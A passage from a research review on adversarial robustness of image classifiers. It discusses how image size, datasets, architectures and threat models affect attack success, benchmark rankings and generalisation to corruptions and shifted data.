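This goes to zero as $g$ grows. It falls by a factor of almost 6 between CIFAR-10 and a 224-pixel image, close to the factor of 7 given by the square-root law. But the limit on the $\ell_2$ length levels off as $g$ grows.

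Haldar and colleagues found that extra pixels can make a network more vulnerable even when they carry no information. They added grey borders of different widths to MNIST images, keeping the digits the same size. As the borders widened, the $\ell_2$ length of the perturbation needed to fool the networks fell at first and then levelled off.

Haldar and colleagues then used ordinary training to teach networks to tell dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs 64, 128 and 320 pixels wide. The number of values per image increased 25-fold, from 12,288 to 307,200, while one estimate of the intrinsic dimension rose only from 20.9 to 22.8. Averaged over 30 seeds, accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks was lower for larger images. Haldar and colleagues argue that adversarial training should close the gap between image sizes, because it exposes the network to changes in every direction, but they did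 not test this. Simon-Gabriel's results on enlarged images support the idea. The VegSeed and Food-30 results support it only partly, since adversarial training made those networks more robust but did not stop the change per value from falling.

### Why attacks on large images are easier to detect

Lorenz and colleagues found that AutoAttack at 8/255 becomes easier to detect as images grow, which seems to conflict with larger images being easier to attack. The arithmetic of budgets can explain both. A detector can add up weak evidence over many pixels, much as an attacker adds up weak effects. In the simplest case, the detector looks for a known pattern $\delta$ in random noise of size $\sigma$ per value. The strength of the signal relative to the noise is then

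$$\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma} = \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{d}}{\sigma}$$

With 49 times as many values, the signal is 7 times as strong. The true factor will differ because real detectors aren't given the pattern in advance and photographs aren't random noise, but more values should still make the signal stronger.

A fixed budget also allows much more change than an attack on a large image needs. For the ordinary ResNet-50 on Food-30, changing every value by 8/255 produces a change with an $\ell_2$ length of 3.5 at 64 pixels and 21.7 at 400. The typical length needed to change the model's answer is only 0.41 at 64 pixels and 0.91 at 400, so the full change is about 9 times what is needed at the smaller size and 24 times at the larger. An attacker who stops once the answer changes therefore gives the detector much less to find than one who uses the full budget. This fits Lorenz's other results,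 in which image size made little difference to detection at 1/255 and 2/255, or for attacks designed to find the smallest sufficient change.

In Gilmer's experiment with spheres, adversarial points are ordinary errors that happen to lie near correctly classified points, so nothing distinguishes them from other errors. Detecting AutoAttack may therefore depend more on how much unnecessary change the attack makes than on any property common to all adversarial examples. Much less of the change is unnecessary against adversarially trained networks, so attacks on them may be harder to detect. On Food-30 at 400 pixels, for example, a perturbation of 8/255 is only about 4 times what the adversarially trained ResNet-50 can withstand.

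## Whether methods and rankings carry over from small datasets to larger ones

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet differ in more than image size. ImageNet has 100 times as many classes and about 25 times as many training images, and RobustBench tests it with half the $\ell_\infty$ budget. Any of these differences could change a robustness score, the order of two methods or a general finding. Of the three, scores carry over worst and a few general findings carry over best. Rankings are harder to judge because the largest comparisons of methods cover only small images.

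### Scores

Bunzel's averages for the four RobustBench leaderboards show how far apart the scores are.

| Leaderboard | Budget | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share of correct answers kept | Loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 61% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 83% | 3.5 points |
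| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 48% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 64% | 8.5 points |

The share kept is the average robust accuracy divided by the average clean accuracy. The last column compares each model with an undefended model of the same architecture, or of a similar architecture if Bunzel found no published figure for the same one.

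CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are the easiest to compare because they have the same image size, the same number of images and, in two of the rows, the same perturbation budget. Average robust accuracy is still 21 points lower on CIFAR-100. The gap between the leading models is even larger, with 75.3% on CIFAR-10 and 44.8% on CIFAR-100, although both are large networks of the same family with the same finishing step, MeanSparse.

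The averages of 46.7% on ImageNet and 53.4% on CIFAR-10 aren't comparable, because the attacker may change each colour value only half as much on ImageNet. The leaderboards also contain different models from different years, so each average partly depends on which models people chose to submit. Robust ImageNet models published in 2019 had an average clean accuracy of 62.6%, compared with 77.4% for those from 2024.

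The loss of 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 is the least certain figure in the table, because only 10 of the 38 models have an exact match among undefended networks. Even using the 14.0-point loss for those 10, robust models lose roughly twice as much clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10.

Testing how much the data alone can change robustness requires keeping the networks the same. In *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021) trained three kinds of network on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 20 runs each and the same starting weights for both datasets. They enlarged the MNIST digits to 32 pixels and gave them three colour channels so that the networks needed no changes. They did not use adversarial training.

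Models for the two datasets differ in clean accuracy, so Kunhardt and colleagues measured how much of it survives as the budget grows:

$$R = \frac{1}{f(0)\,\varepsilon_1}\int_0^{\varepsilon_1} f(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

Here $f(\varepsilon)$ is the accuracy under attack with budget $\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon_1$ is the largest budget tested, 0.3. If the attack never lowers accuracy, $R$ is 1. If nearly every attacked image fools the model, even at small budgets, $R$ is close to 0.

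They also blended each digit in equal parts with a CIFAR-10 photograph, and trained some networks to name the digit and others to name the object. The table gives the average $R$ at the end of training for two of the three networks.

| Images and task | ResNet-50 | Fully connected network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, name the digit | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Blended, name the digit | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Blended, name the object | 0.08 | 0.02 |
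| CIFAR-10, name the object | 0.14 | 0.03 |

With the same kind of blended image, the networks were much more robust when they had to name the digit, so robustness depends on the task. It also depends on the images, because the networks were less robust at naming digits when the digits had a photograph behind them. Part of that drop may come from the blending itself, which halves the digit's contrast and so doubles the perturbation budget relative to that contrast.

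The exact values of $R$ are weak evidence because Kunhardt and colleagues used only the one-step fast gradient sign method, with a budget of 0.3, more than nine times the usual 8/255. But the gap between the two datasets is so wide that a better attack would probably not close it.

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, altered MNIST and CIFAR-10 to make them more alike. They smoothed the MNIST digits, which creates more grey pixels, and saturated the CIFAR-10 photographs, which pushes colour values towards 0 or 1. The images remained recognisable and kept their labels. Kunhardt and colleagues report that such changes could drastically alter robustness, even in adversarially trained models.

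Thresholding probably explains this, since it works on fully saturated photographs, as it does on MNIST, but not on ordinary ones. A robustness score therefore depends partly on the camera and how its images are processed, and these differ between benchmarks, clinics and cars.

### Rankings of architectures on small images

Rankings might stay the same across datasets even though scores don't, but Croce and Hein tested too few methods on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST to settle the question. Two much larger comparisons use NAS-Bench-201, a catalogue of small convolutional networks created to test programs that search for good architectures.

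Every network in the catalogue repeats one building block with six connections. Each connection has one of five operations: a large convolution, a small convolution, average pooling, passing the signal on unchanged, or passing nothing on. This gives $5^6 = 15{,}625$ designs, of which 6,466 are distinct. These form almost 21 million pairs, so having too few methods to compare is no longer a problem.

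In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) attacked all 6,466 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120, which contains 120 ImageNet classes at 16 by 16 pixels. The networks' rankings on the three datasets were positively correlated under the one-step attack, but the correlation (Kendall's tau) was close to zero or negative under the multi-step attacks.

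This is weaker evidence against rankings carrying over than it appears, because Jung and colleagues used networks with ordinary training. Such networks get very few images right under a strong attack, even when the perturbations are small. When thousands of models have accuracies near zero, their order is largely accidental, and there is little reason to expect the same order on another dataset.

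Very low scores may be only part of the explanation. On CIFAR-10 at 1/255, one network kept 54% accuracy under APGD, while the networks that search programs picked for their accuracy under the one-step attack kept only 21% to 23%. Some architectures resist tiny changes better than others, and a one-step attack does not identify them.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, repeated the comparison with adversarial training. They trained each of the 6,466 architectures three times on each of the same three datasets, using a seven-step PGD attack at 8/255, which took about 107,000 GPU hours. When they ranked the networks by average accuracy over several attacks, the rankings on the three datasets were highly correlated.

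The two results are compatible, because attacks on an ordinary network say little about how its architecture will do after adversarial training. Wu, Liu and colleagues measured this with Spearman's coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two sets of ranks and equals 1 when they are identical. They compared two CIFAR-10 measurements on ordinary networks with PGD accuracy at 8/255 after adversarial training:

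| Measured after ordinary training | Correlation with PGD accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.97 |
| PGD accuracy at 8/255 | 0.38 |

The clean accuracy of ordinary networks is a better guide to choosing an architecture for adversarial training than their accuracy under attack. The comparison by Wu, Liu and colleagues is also closer to practice, because few people would rely on an undefended network to resist attacks.

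The best networks can rank differently on different datasets even when the correlation over the whole catalogue is high. The catalogue includes very poor designs, which will rank low on any dataset. The best architecture with no missing connections kept 48.3% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, while the best with four missing connections kept 31.9%. Differences near the top are much smaller. The best search program using only clean accuracy found networks averaging 47.8%, while the best possible choice reached 48.2%. The leading networks could change places on another dataset with almost no effect on the overall correlation.

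Wu, Liu and colleagues suggest searching for a robust architecture on a small dataset and then using it on a larger one. Their results support using small datasets to rule out bad designs. The results are weaker evidence about full-size photographs, because the ImageNet images in the study are only 16 by 16 pixels, smaller than those in CIFAR-10. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 196 times as many pixels. The catalogue of architectures also contains no transformers, the networks that do best on ImageNet.

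These experiments also changed only the architecture, not the training method. Rankings of training methods may be less stable. In Pan's comparison, NuAT ranked first on CIFAR-10 but last on CIFAR-100.

### From CIFAR-10 to full-size ImageNet

The ideal experiment would be to train the same methods on both CIFAR-10 and full-size ImageNet and compare the two rankings. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) tested eight models on each dataset with 15 attacks, but it relied on models that other researchers had published. The two sets of models share only an undefended network and one defence, which compresses each image as a JPEG before classifying it, so the rankings can't be compared.

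That defence does show how much a method's side effects can vary between datasets. On CIFAR-10, the model with JPEG compression had a clean accuracy of 80.9%, compared with 92.6% for the undefended network. On ImageNet, the figures were 77.3% and 78.0%. Compression removes fine detail, and an image 32 pixels wide probably has little detail that a classifier can do without.

Dong and colleagues also found that the order of two defences on the same dataset can change with the budget or the number of attack steps. For example, at a budget of 8/255, Wu, Liu and colleagues' best design with no missing connections scored 16 points higher than their best with four missing. At 32/255, the sparse design led by 1.9% to 0.8%. Both scores are too low to be useful in practice, but the reversal shows that a method could rank differently on the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet leaderboards just because their budgets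 differ.

### Why different architectures lead

The leaderboards differ most clearly in architecture. In July 2026, the top models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were WideResNets, while the top model on ImageNet was a Swin-L transformer, with 78.8% clean accuracy and 62.1% robust accuracy. All three models used MeanSparse as a finishing step, so it can't explain the difference.

A WideResNet is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. This builds in two useful assumptions, that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses attention to share information between them. It has fewer built-in assumptions, so it must learn more from its training images. ConvNeXts, which also do well on ImageNet, are convolutional networks with many design features borrowed from transformers,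 so the division isn't simply between convolution and attention.

The usual explanation is that transformers need more data. CIFAR-10's training set is small enough for a transformer to memorise without learning much that helps on new images, while ImageNet's is far larger. If this is right, transformers should catch up on CIFAR-10 once they have enough images of the same kind.

Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, tested this with 50 million artificial CIFAR-10-style images. Their smaller transformer, ViT-B/2, splits each image into 2×2-pixel patches. They trained it with TRADES and varied the proportion of artificial images. The table shows accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack at 8/255, which is probably about two points higher than it would be under AutoAttack.

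| Artificial images in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 62.6% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

The 17-point gain shows how much this transformer depends on extra data. Wu, Song and colleagues didn't repeat the whole series with a WideResNet, so the gain doesn't show whether a WideResNet depends less on extra data. The best proportion was 90% for their transformer and 80% for WideResNets in earlier work they cite, and they take this as a sign that transformers need more data. But the transformer's scores at 80% and 90% differ by only a quarter of a point, which different seeds could easily produce.

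Under AutoAttack, the transformer and the WideResNet were almost level when both had the same 50 million artificial images and 2,000 passes of training:

| Dataset | ViT-B/2, 85 million parameters | WideResNet-70-16, 267 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 71.3% | 70.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.7% | 42.7% |

The transformer matched the WideResNet with less than a third of the parameters and a little over half the computation per image. Most of its later lead came from more training. A larger transformer reached 75.0% on CIFAR-10 after 10,000 passes, compared with 73.7% for the WideResNet by Bartoldson and colleagues, which was trained on more and better artificial images. MeanSparse has since raised the WideResNet record to 75.3%. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of such scores is about 0.4 points, so the best transformer and the best WideResNet are practically tied.

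The training method, as well as a lack of data, may have held transformers back. Wu, Song and colleagues replaced stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual way to train a WideResNet, with a newer method called Lion. With SGD and plenty of data, the transformer reached only 75.1% clean accuracy, and they reported no robust accuracy for it. With Lion, its clean accuracy was 94.4%. The change made almost no difference to a small WideResNet, whose accuracy under AutoAttack was 67.3% with SGD and 67.4% with Lion. Some earlier transformers may therefore have done badly on CIFAR-10 because researchers trained them with settings that suited WideResNets.

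Even so, the experiment greatly weakens the idea that WideResNets are better suited to small images, because the transformer caught up at the same image size once it had more training images and suitable training. A researcher who had compared the two on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 images might have rejected the architecture that now leads on ImageNet. The number of training images may matter at least as much as image resolution for architecture rankings.

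### General findings that recur

Adversarial training makes networks more robust on every dataset in these comparisons. Dong and colleagues found that adversarially trained models were the most robust on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and that their robustness extended to some threat models not used in training. Choosing a good architecture without adversarial training improves robustness much less. On CIFAR-10, the best network in the NAS-Bench-201 catalogue averaged about 30% accuracy over four attacks after ordinary training, compared with about 60% for the best network after adversarial training.

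Robust models also lose clean accuracy on larger datasets. Bunzel matched 184 robust models with undefended networks of the same or a similar architecture. Nearly all the robust models were less accurate on clean images, and the largest gain was 0.4 points. The size of the loss depends heavily on the dataset and the budget, as the leaderboard averages show, and it has shrunk over time. In 2019, robust ImageNet models averaged 25 points less clean accuracy than the best undefended model at the time. By 2024, the difference was about 14 points.

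The evidence that robustness needs more data is strong for CIFAR and weaker elsewhere. Schmidt and colleagues proved this need only for their artificial Gaussian dataset. On CIFAR-10, Wu, Song and colleagues improved both the clean and robust accuracy of their transformer with artificial images. On CIFAR-100, one type of WideResNet reached 34.6% robust accuracy with a million artificial images and 42.7% with 50 million, but the second model also trained for longer and used images from a better generator.

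The ImageNet leaderboard offers little evidence on whether robustness requires more training data, because 29 of its 30 robust models used no additional data. The need for more data disappeared on Schmidt's binary dataset, so the finding should carry over better to photographs than to images that a model can clean up by rounding pixel values.

### A finding that does not fully recur

Jones and colleagues claimed that networks become more alike as they become more robust. Klabunde and colleagues found that this held only partly outside ImageNet, even for internal activations. They also compared the networks' outputs, which matter more to a user.

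Robust models agreed with each other less often on ordinary images as their robustness increased, even on ImageNet. Robust models are less accurate, which gives them more opportunities to disagree, but they agreed much less often than their accuracies allowed.

The result was different for images that contained mainly the features one network relies on. To make such an image, Klabunde and colleagues took a picture from another class and altered it until the network's activations nearly matched those for a target picture. They then showed it to a second network. The two networks agreed more on these images as robustness increased, on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. More robust networks therefore seem to use more similar features, and this narrower finding carries over better than the original one.

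Klabunde and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the last layer, which turns activations into an answer. When they replaced this layer in the most robust ImageNet models with a new one trained on ordinary images, the models agreed more often but lost some clean accuracy and some robustness.

### Robust models as starting points for other tasks

Researchers also use "transfer" to mean that a robust model does well when trained further on a new task, which has little to do with whether benchmark results carry over. In 2020, Salman and colleagues took networks trained to classify ImageNet, trained them further on other image tasks, and measured clean accuracy. Networks whose ImageNet training was adversarial often did better than ordinary ones, although they were less accurate on ImageNet itself.

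This claim is about reusing a network's parameters, and it gives people a reason to try a robust ImageNet model even if they don't expect attacks. But higher clean accuracy on the new task doesn't show that the final model still resists attacks, or that the most robust method on ImageNet would also be the most robust there.

Robustness can change a great deal during further training. Kunhardt and colleagues took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and trained them further on MNIST, and vice versa. For ResNet-50, $R$ on MNIST was 0.57 with or without earlier training on CIFAR-10, while $R$ on CIFAR-10 was 0.11 with earlier training on MNIST and 0.14 without it. The last dataset largely determined how robust the network was. None of these networks had adversarial training, so a network that starts out robust might keep more of its robustness, but testing this requires attacking the model after it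 has been adapted to the new task.

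## Whether robustness to small pixel changes predicts robustness to other changes

Researchers who compare CIFAR-10 with ImageNet change the images but keep the same kind of attack, which can change every pixel slightly. Some critics think this threat model is a bigger problem than image size. If they are right, a carmaker would learn as little from large photographs attacked at 4/255 as from CIFAR-10, because the people and accidents that cause real failures rarely keep every pixel change that small.

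### Attackers without a pixel budget

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, sorted attackers by what they have to preserve:

- **An indistinguishable change.** The attacker receives a random image and may change it only in ways that nobody can see.
- **The content.** Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past a copyright filter, but the viewers will put up with cropping or a wide border.
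- **An innocent appearance.** Someone who wants to get past a face recognition camera while guards are watching can wear any disguise that looks like a real face.
- **A payload.** A spammer can send any message that delivers the advertisement.
- **Nothing.** A thief with a stolen phone can hold anything in front of its camera.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make a change indistinguishable from the original, and found no convincing case. Attackers may prefer a change that is hard to notice, but if it fails they can try a more obvious one. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works against every model. Even without an attacker, cars have to cope with signs that the wind has blown down and pedestrians wearing shirts with road signs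 printed on them.

The usual norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel barely changes how it looks, but for most images it is a large change in every $\ell_p$ norm.

The simplest attack Gilmer and colleagues describe is the "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and waits for the model to make an ordinary mistake. Defences that lower accuracy on clean images make this attack succeed more often. By Bunzel's averages, robust CIFAR-10 models misclassify 12.5% of clean images and comparable undefended models about 4.9%, so the attack works about two and a half times as often on the robust models.

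They also attacked the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, which had withstood many attacks within its budget of 0.3. They changed the background by any amount but left the digit and the pixels next to it alone. Accuracy fell to 0%, although people could still read the digits. Drawing a line at a random position and angle also worked, and typically took six tries. Both attacks go far beyond the budget, so neither refutes what Mądry and colleagues had claimed, but a real attacker would have no reason to stay within it.

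### What a budget is good for

A budget on pixel changes makes robustness easy to score. If a small enough change can't alter the true label, a computer can attack thousands of images and mark the answers without anyone checking what the altered images show. (The invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues found are exceptions.) Nobody has a comparable formula for whether an image still clearly shows the same person. Gilmer and colleagues accept that measurable rules made follow-up research easier. They add that Goodfellow and colleagues, who helped to establish these rules, meant them as a toy problem and hoped its solution would generalise.

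A robustness claim that sets a precise limit on pixel changes is also much easier to test than a claim to resist "realistic attacks", and Athalye and colleagues refuted many such precise claims. Croce and colleagues warn that a good score on RobustBench doesn't guarantee safety in use, but they consider the threat model realistic when an attacker can submit an image file directly.

Goodfellow, who was also one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagreed with the others about the test set attack. In Goodfellow's view, the choice between a robust model and an ordinary one should depend on how often attackers appear. Suppose that a share $p$ of all images comes from attackers who keep to the budget, and that they always fool the undefended model. With the CIFAR-10 averages, the robust model makes fewer mistakes overall if

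$$87.5\,(1-p) + 53.4\,p > 95.1\,(1-p)$$

This holds when $p$ is above 12.5%, or one image in eight. A similar calculation by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow gave 7.1% for one defence. Few systems are attacked that often, though a single successful attack may do far more harm than an ordinary mistake.

### Corruptions and new photographs

Gilmer and colleagues also claimed that the best defences against small pixel changes didn't seem to help against anything else. RobustBench's analysis is more encouraging. Croce and colleagues measured the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 models on three other sets of images, without any attack. CIFAR-10-C adds common corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, CIFAR-10.1 has new photographs from the original source, and CINIC-10 includes shrunken ImageNet photographs. Models with higher robust accuracy tended to be more accurate on all three. On the corrupted images,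 robust models, especially those trained against $\ell_2$ attacks, often did much better than ordinary ones. However, most of the models trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks were worse than an ordinary model at detecting images that belonged to none of their classes.

The correlation is hard to interpret because the models with higher robust accuracy often had higher clean accuracy too, and that alone could explain their better results on new images. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a way to separate the two. They define the effective robustness of a model $f$ as

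$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test set, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted test set, and $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with the same standard accuracy usually reach. If ordinary models with 80% standard accuracy usually get 68% on the shifted test set, a model with 80% standard accuracy that gets 71% has an effective robustness of 3 points.

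Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Some conditions were synthetic, including corruptions and PGD attacks, and others used unaltered images from new sources. Robustness to the synthetic changes predicted robustness on the unaltered images weakly at best. Standard accuracy predicted accuracy on new photographs almost perfectly, and most methods designed to improve robustness did not raise accuracy on those photographs beyond that prediction.

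Adversarial training did help with one natural shift. Neighbouring video frames can look the same to a person but get different answers from a model, much as with small pixel attacks. On the worst frame in each group, adversarially trained models scored 6.7 points higher than expected on one set of videos and 4.9 on another. But they had started with lower accuracy, and on those frames they were still on average 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate than the same network (ResNet-50) without adversarial training.

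Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only method that helped with several natural shifts. The gains on new photographs were only one or two points, and one model trained on 300 million images showed no gain.

These models date from 2020 or earlier, but later work gives more reasons for caution. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) reports that a model's advantage under one shift can disappear when that shift gets slightly stronger, and that this also happens with large pretrained models. So a comparison of models at one level of fog or noise may not hold at the next.

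### Corruption tests and MNIST-C

On MNIST, adversarial training made models worse at handling corruptions. Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, applied 15 corruptions to the test digits, each strong enough to cause errors but weak enough that people could still read the digit. They compared an ordinary network with three adversarially trained ones:

| Test images | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained networks |
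|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.2% | 98.4% to 98.9% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 91.2% | 78.9% to 81.1% |
| Brighter | 97.3% | 10.4% to 44.6% |
| Fog | 91.7% | 50.1% to 65.2% |
| Impulse noise | 95.2% | 50.3% to 57.5% |
| Outlines only | 67.2% | 79.8% to 82.6% |

Mu and Gilmer attribute the losses to thresholding, which also makes MNIST easy to defend against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. If brightening an image lifts the black background above the threshold, the background turns white and the digit disappears. The networks also differed in design, so adversarial training may not explain the whole gap. But a drop from 97% to 10%, which is no better than guessing, is too large to blame on a slightly different network. On CIFAR-10, another small benchmark, the photographs have no such threshold, and adversarial training usually helps with corruptions rather than hurting.

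Mu and Gilmer also argue that corruption tests are easier to reproduce than attack tests. The corrupted images are fixed and don't depend on the model, so anyone who runs the same model gets the same accuracy. A model's measured robust accuracy, however, can fall years later when someone develops a better attack. Randomness in the attack is a minor problem. When Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack with four different seeds, the standard deviation of robust accuracy was never more than 0.02 percentage points, though each run on one CIFAR-10 model took almost 12 hours.

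But fixed corruptions are easy to train for. When Mu and Gilmer trained their ordinary network further on all 31 corruptions they had considered, its average accuracy rose to about 98%. When they left one corruption out of the training, accuracy on that corruption rose only from 90.4% to 91.7% on average. A high score is therefore meaningful only if the developers didn't train on the test corruptions, which a user can't tell from the score. Croce and colleagues add that artificial fog and noise may differ from what real cameras record.

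### Larger models and more data

If pixel robustness is a poor guide to other changes, something else may be a better one. For *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested 36 image models with up to 2.9 billion parameters, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They used six kinds of change with no pixel budget: random shifts in colour and brightness, two families of geometric masks, manipulations with added objects, common corruptions, and artistic versions of the ImageNet classes. Their attack success rate counts only images that the model had classified correctly before the change. (For sets with no clean originals, they estimated it from two accuracies, a method that came out about 3 points too low on average in their checks.)

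The average success rate fell by 3.2 with every tenfold increase in training images and by 13.4 with every tenfold increase in parameters. The abstract gives both figures as percentages, but the fitted equations show that they are percentage points. For model size, the equation is

$$\text{attack success rate} = 141.18 - 13.39\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

which gives 34.1% for 100 million parameters and 20.7% for a billion. That is a drop of 13.4 points, or 39% of the original rate.

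Larger models usually train on more images. Across these 36 models, the correlation between model size and dataset size is 0.59, so each single-factor equation includes some of the other factor's effect. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, a tenfold increase in parameters still lowered the success rate by 12.5 points, but a tenfold increase in data lowered it by only 0.5. Image quality seems to have mattered more than the number of images. DINOv2-G, trained on 142 million selected images, had the lowest success rate at 10.3%, and models trained on about 155 times as many images from the web did slightly worse. This qualifies Taori's finding about larger datasets, although a comparison of 36 models with different designs and training methods can't isolate any single cause.

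None of these changes adapts to the model under attack, so most of them are closer to common corruptions than to PGD. The 36 models also had no adversarial training. The experiment suggests how to make such failures rarer, but it can't show whether a high RobustBench score would have predicted them.

### What a robust accuracy score predicts

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test, *OODRobustBench*. They evaluated 706 models, nearly all adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The tests covered 23 shifted versions of the data and six attacks that most of the models had not trained on. AutoAttack would have taken too long, so they used a pixel attack about 32 times as fast, whose results were within 0.2 points of AutoAttack's on average.

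When the same pixel attack was applied to shifted images, scores fell by an average of 18 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 27 points on ImageNet at 4/255. The leading CIFAR-10 model fell from 70.7% to 44.4%, and the leading ImageNet model from 59.8% to 23.6%. Li and colleagues point out that the most robust models lose the most points, which they describe as diminishing returns. However, the leading CIFAR-10 model kept 63% of its original score, while one of the weakest models in their published comparison kept 58%.

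The models' ranking was much more stable than their scores. The table covers CIFAR-10 models trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks at 8/255. It reports $R^2$, the share of the variation in one measurement that a linear fit on another accounts for.

| What robust accuracy is used to predict | Strength of the relation |
|---|---|
| Robust accuracy on most kinds of shifted image | $R^2$ above 0.9 |
| Robust accuracy under noise, fog or low contrast | weaker |
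| Resistance to a larger pixel budget or another norm | $R^2$ above 0.7 |
| Resistance to recolouring | strong |
| Resistance to LPA, which limits the change by an estimate of what people notice | $R^2$ near 0 |
| Resistance to StAdv, which bends the image slightly | $R^2$ near 0 |
| Plain accuracy on shifted images | no evident relation |

Recolouring may be the exception among the unfamiliar attacks because a mild version also changes each colour value only a little. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found across 229 models that adversarial training also improves resistance to random changes within the budget. Training on random changes protects much less against attacks.

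The last row of the table seems to contradict RobustBench's analysis, but the two sets of models differ. Croce and colleagues used a few dozen published models, in which clean and robust accuracy had often improved together. Li and colleagues added hundreds of their own, many with high clean accuracy and poor robustness, and the relation disappeared. Clean accuracy did predict plain accuracy on most kinds of shifted image, with an $R^2$ above 0.9. If the concern is fog rather than attackers, clean accuracy is therefore a better guide than adversarial robustness, and testing the model on foggy images is better still.

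The high values of $R^2$ depend partly on weak models, which do badly everywhere. When Li and colleagues removed them, the relation became considerably weaker for noise, fog, frost and low contrast. Some good models also don't fit the relation. One by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli lost 46 points of robust accuracy under Gaussian noise, where the average loss was 9, and fell from 22nd place on the original images to 57th overall. A model by Pang and colleagues rose from 70th to 3rd because it resisted the unfamiliar attacks well. Part of that rise might be because those attacks were weak, since Li and colleagues checked only their pixel attack against AutoAttack.

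Three of their CIFAR-10 models show how much robustness can differ from one kind of change to another. CARD-Deck led RobustBench's ranking for common corruptions, and PAT trains against changes that are small according to an estimate of human perception.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on shifted images | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Accuracy under four attacks without a pixel norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
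| PGD adversarial training | 83.4% | 64.6% | 49.4% | 19.1% |
| CARD-Deck | 96.5% | 83.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| PAT | 71.6% | 57.1% | 28.6% | 48.4% |

Each model does best on the kind of change it was developed to handle. PAT has an advantage in the last column because some of those attacks resemble the ones used in its training. The three networks also differ in design. Even so, a buyer who chose by robust accuracy alone would pick the PGD model, which is far less accurate than CARD-Deck on shifted images and much easier than PAT to fool with the other attacks. No model yet handles every kind of change well. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai et al., 2023) tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, and every model did worse than random guessing against the worst of these attacks.

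## Evidence from medical imaging

Medical imaging helps test whether benchmark results carry over, because researchers have run similar attacks on tiny medical images and on much larger ones. The images differ from CIFAR-10 in ways that could affect robustness. Chest X-rays and mammograms are often 1,000 pixels or more across and have no colour, while retinal photographs and tissue slides are full of fine texture. A collapsed lung may show only as a thin line near the edge of an X-ray, whereas the labelled object takes up much of a CIFAR-10 picture.

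Medical imaging data are often scarce. The largest chest X-ray collections have over 100,000 images, but a lung ultrasound dataset may contain a few thousand frames from about 200 videos. Developers therefore usually start with a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tune it, or train it further, on medical images.

Robust accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, although a missed melanoma can kill a patient, while a false alarm usually leads to another test. If 95 of 100 patients are healthy, a model that calls everyone healthy is useless but 95% accurate. Medical studies therefore often report balanced accuracy, the average of each class's accuracy, which is 50% in this example. Another common measure is AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher disease score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than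 guessing. Under attack, AUC can fall to 0, which means that every diseased image scores below every healthy one.

### Who would attack a medical image

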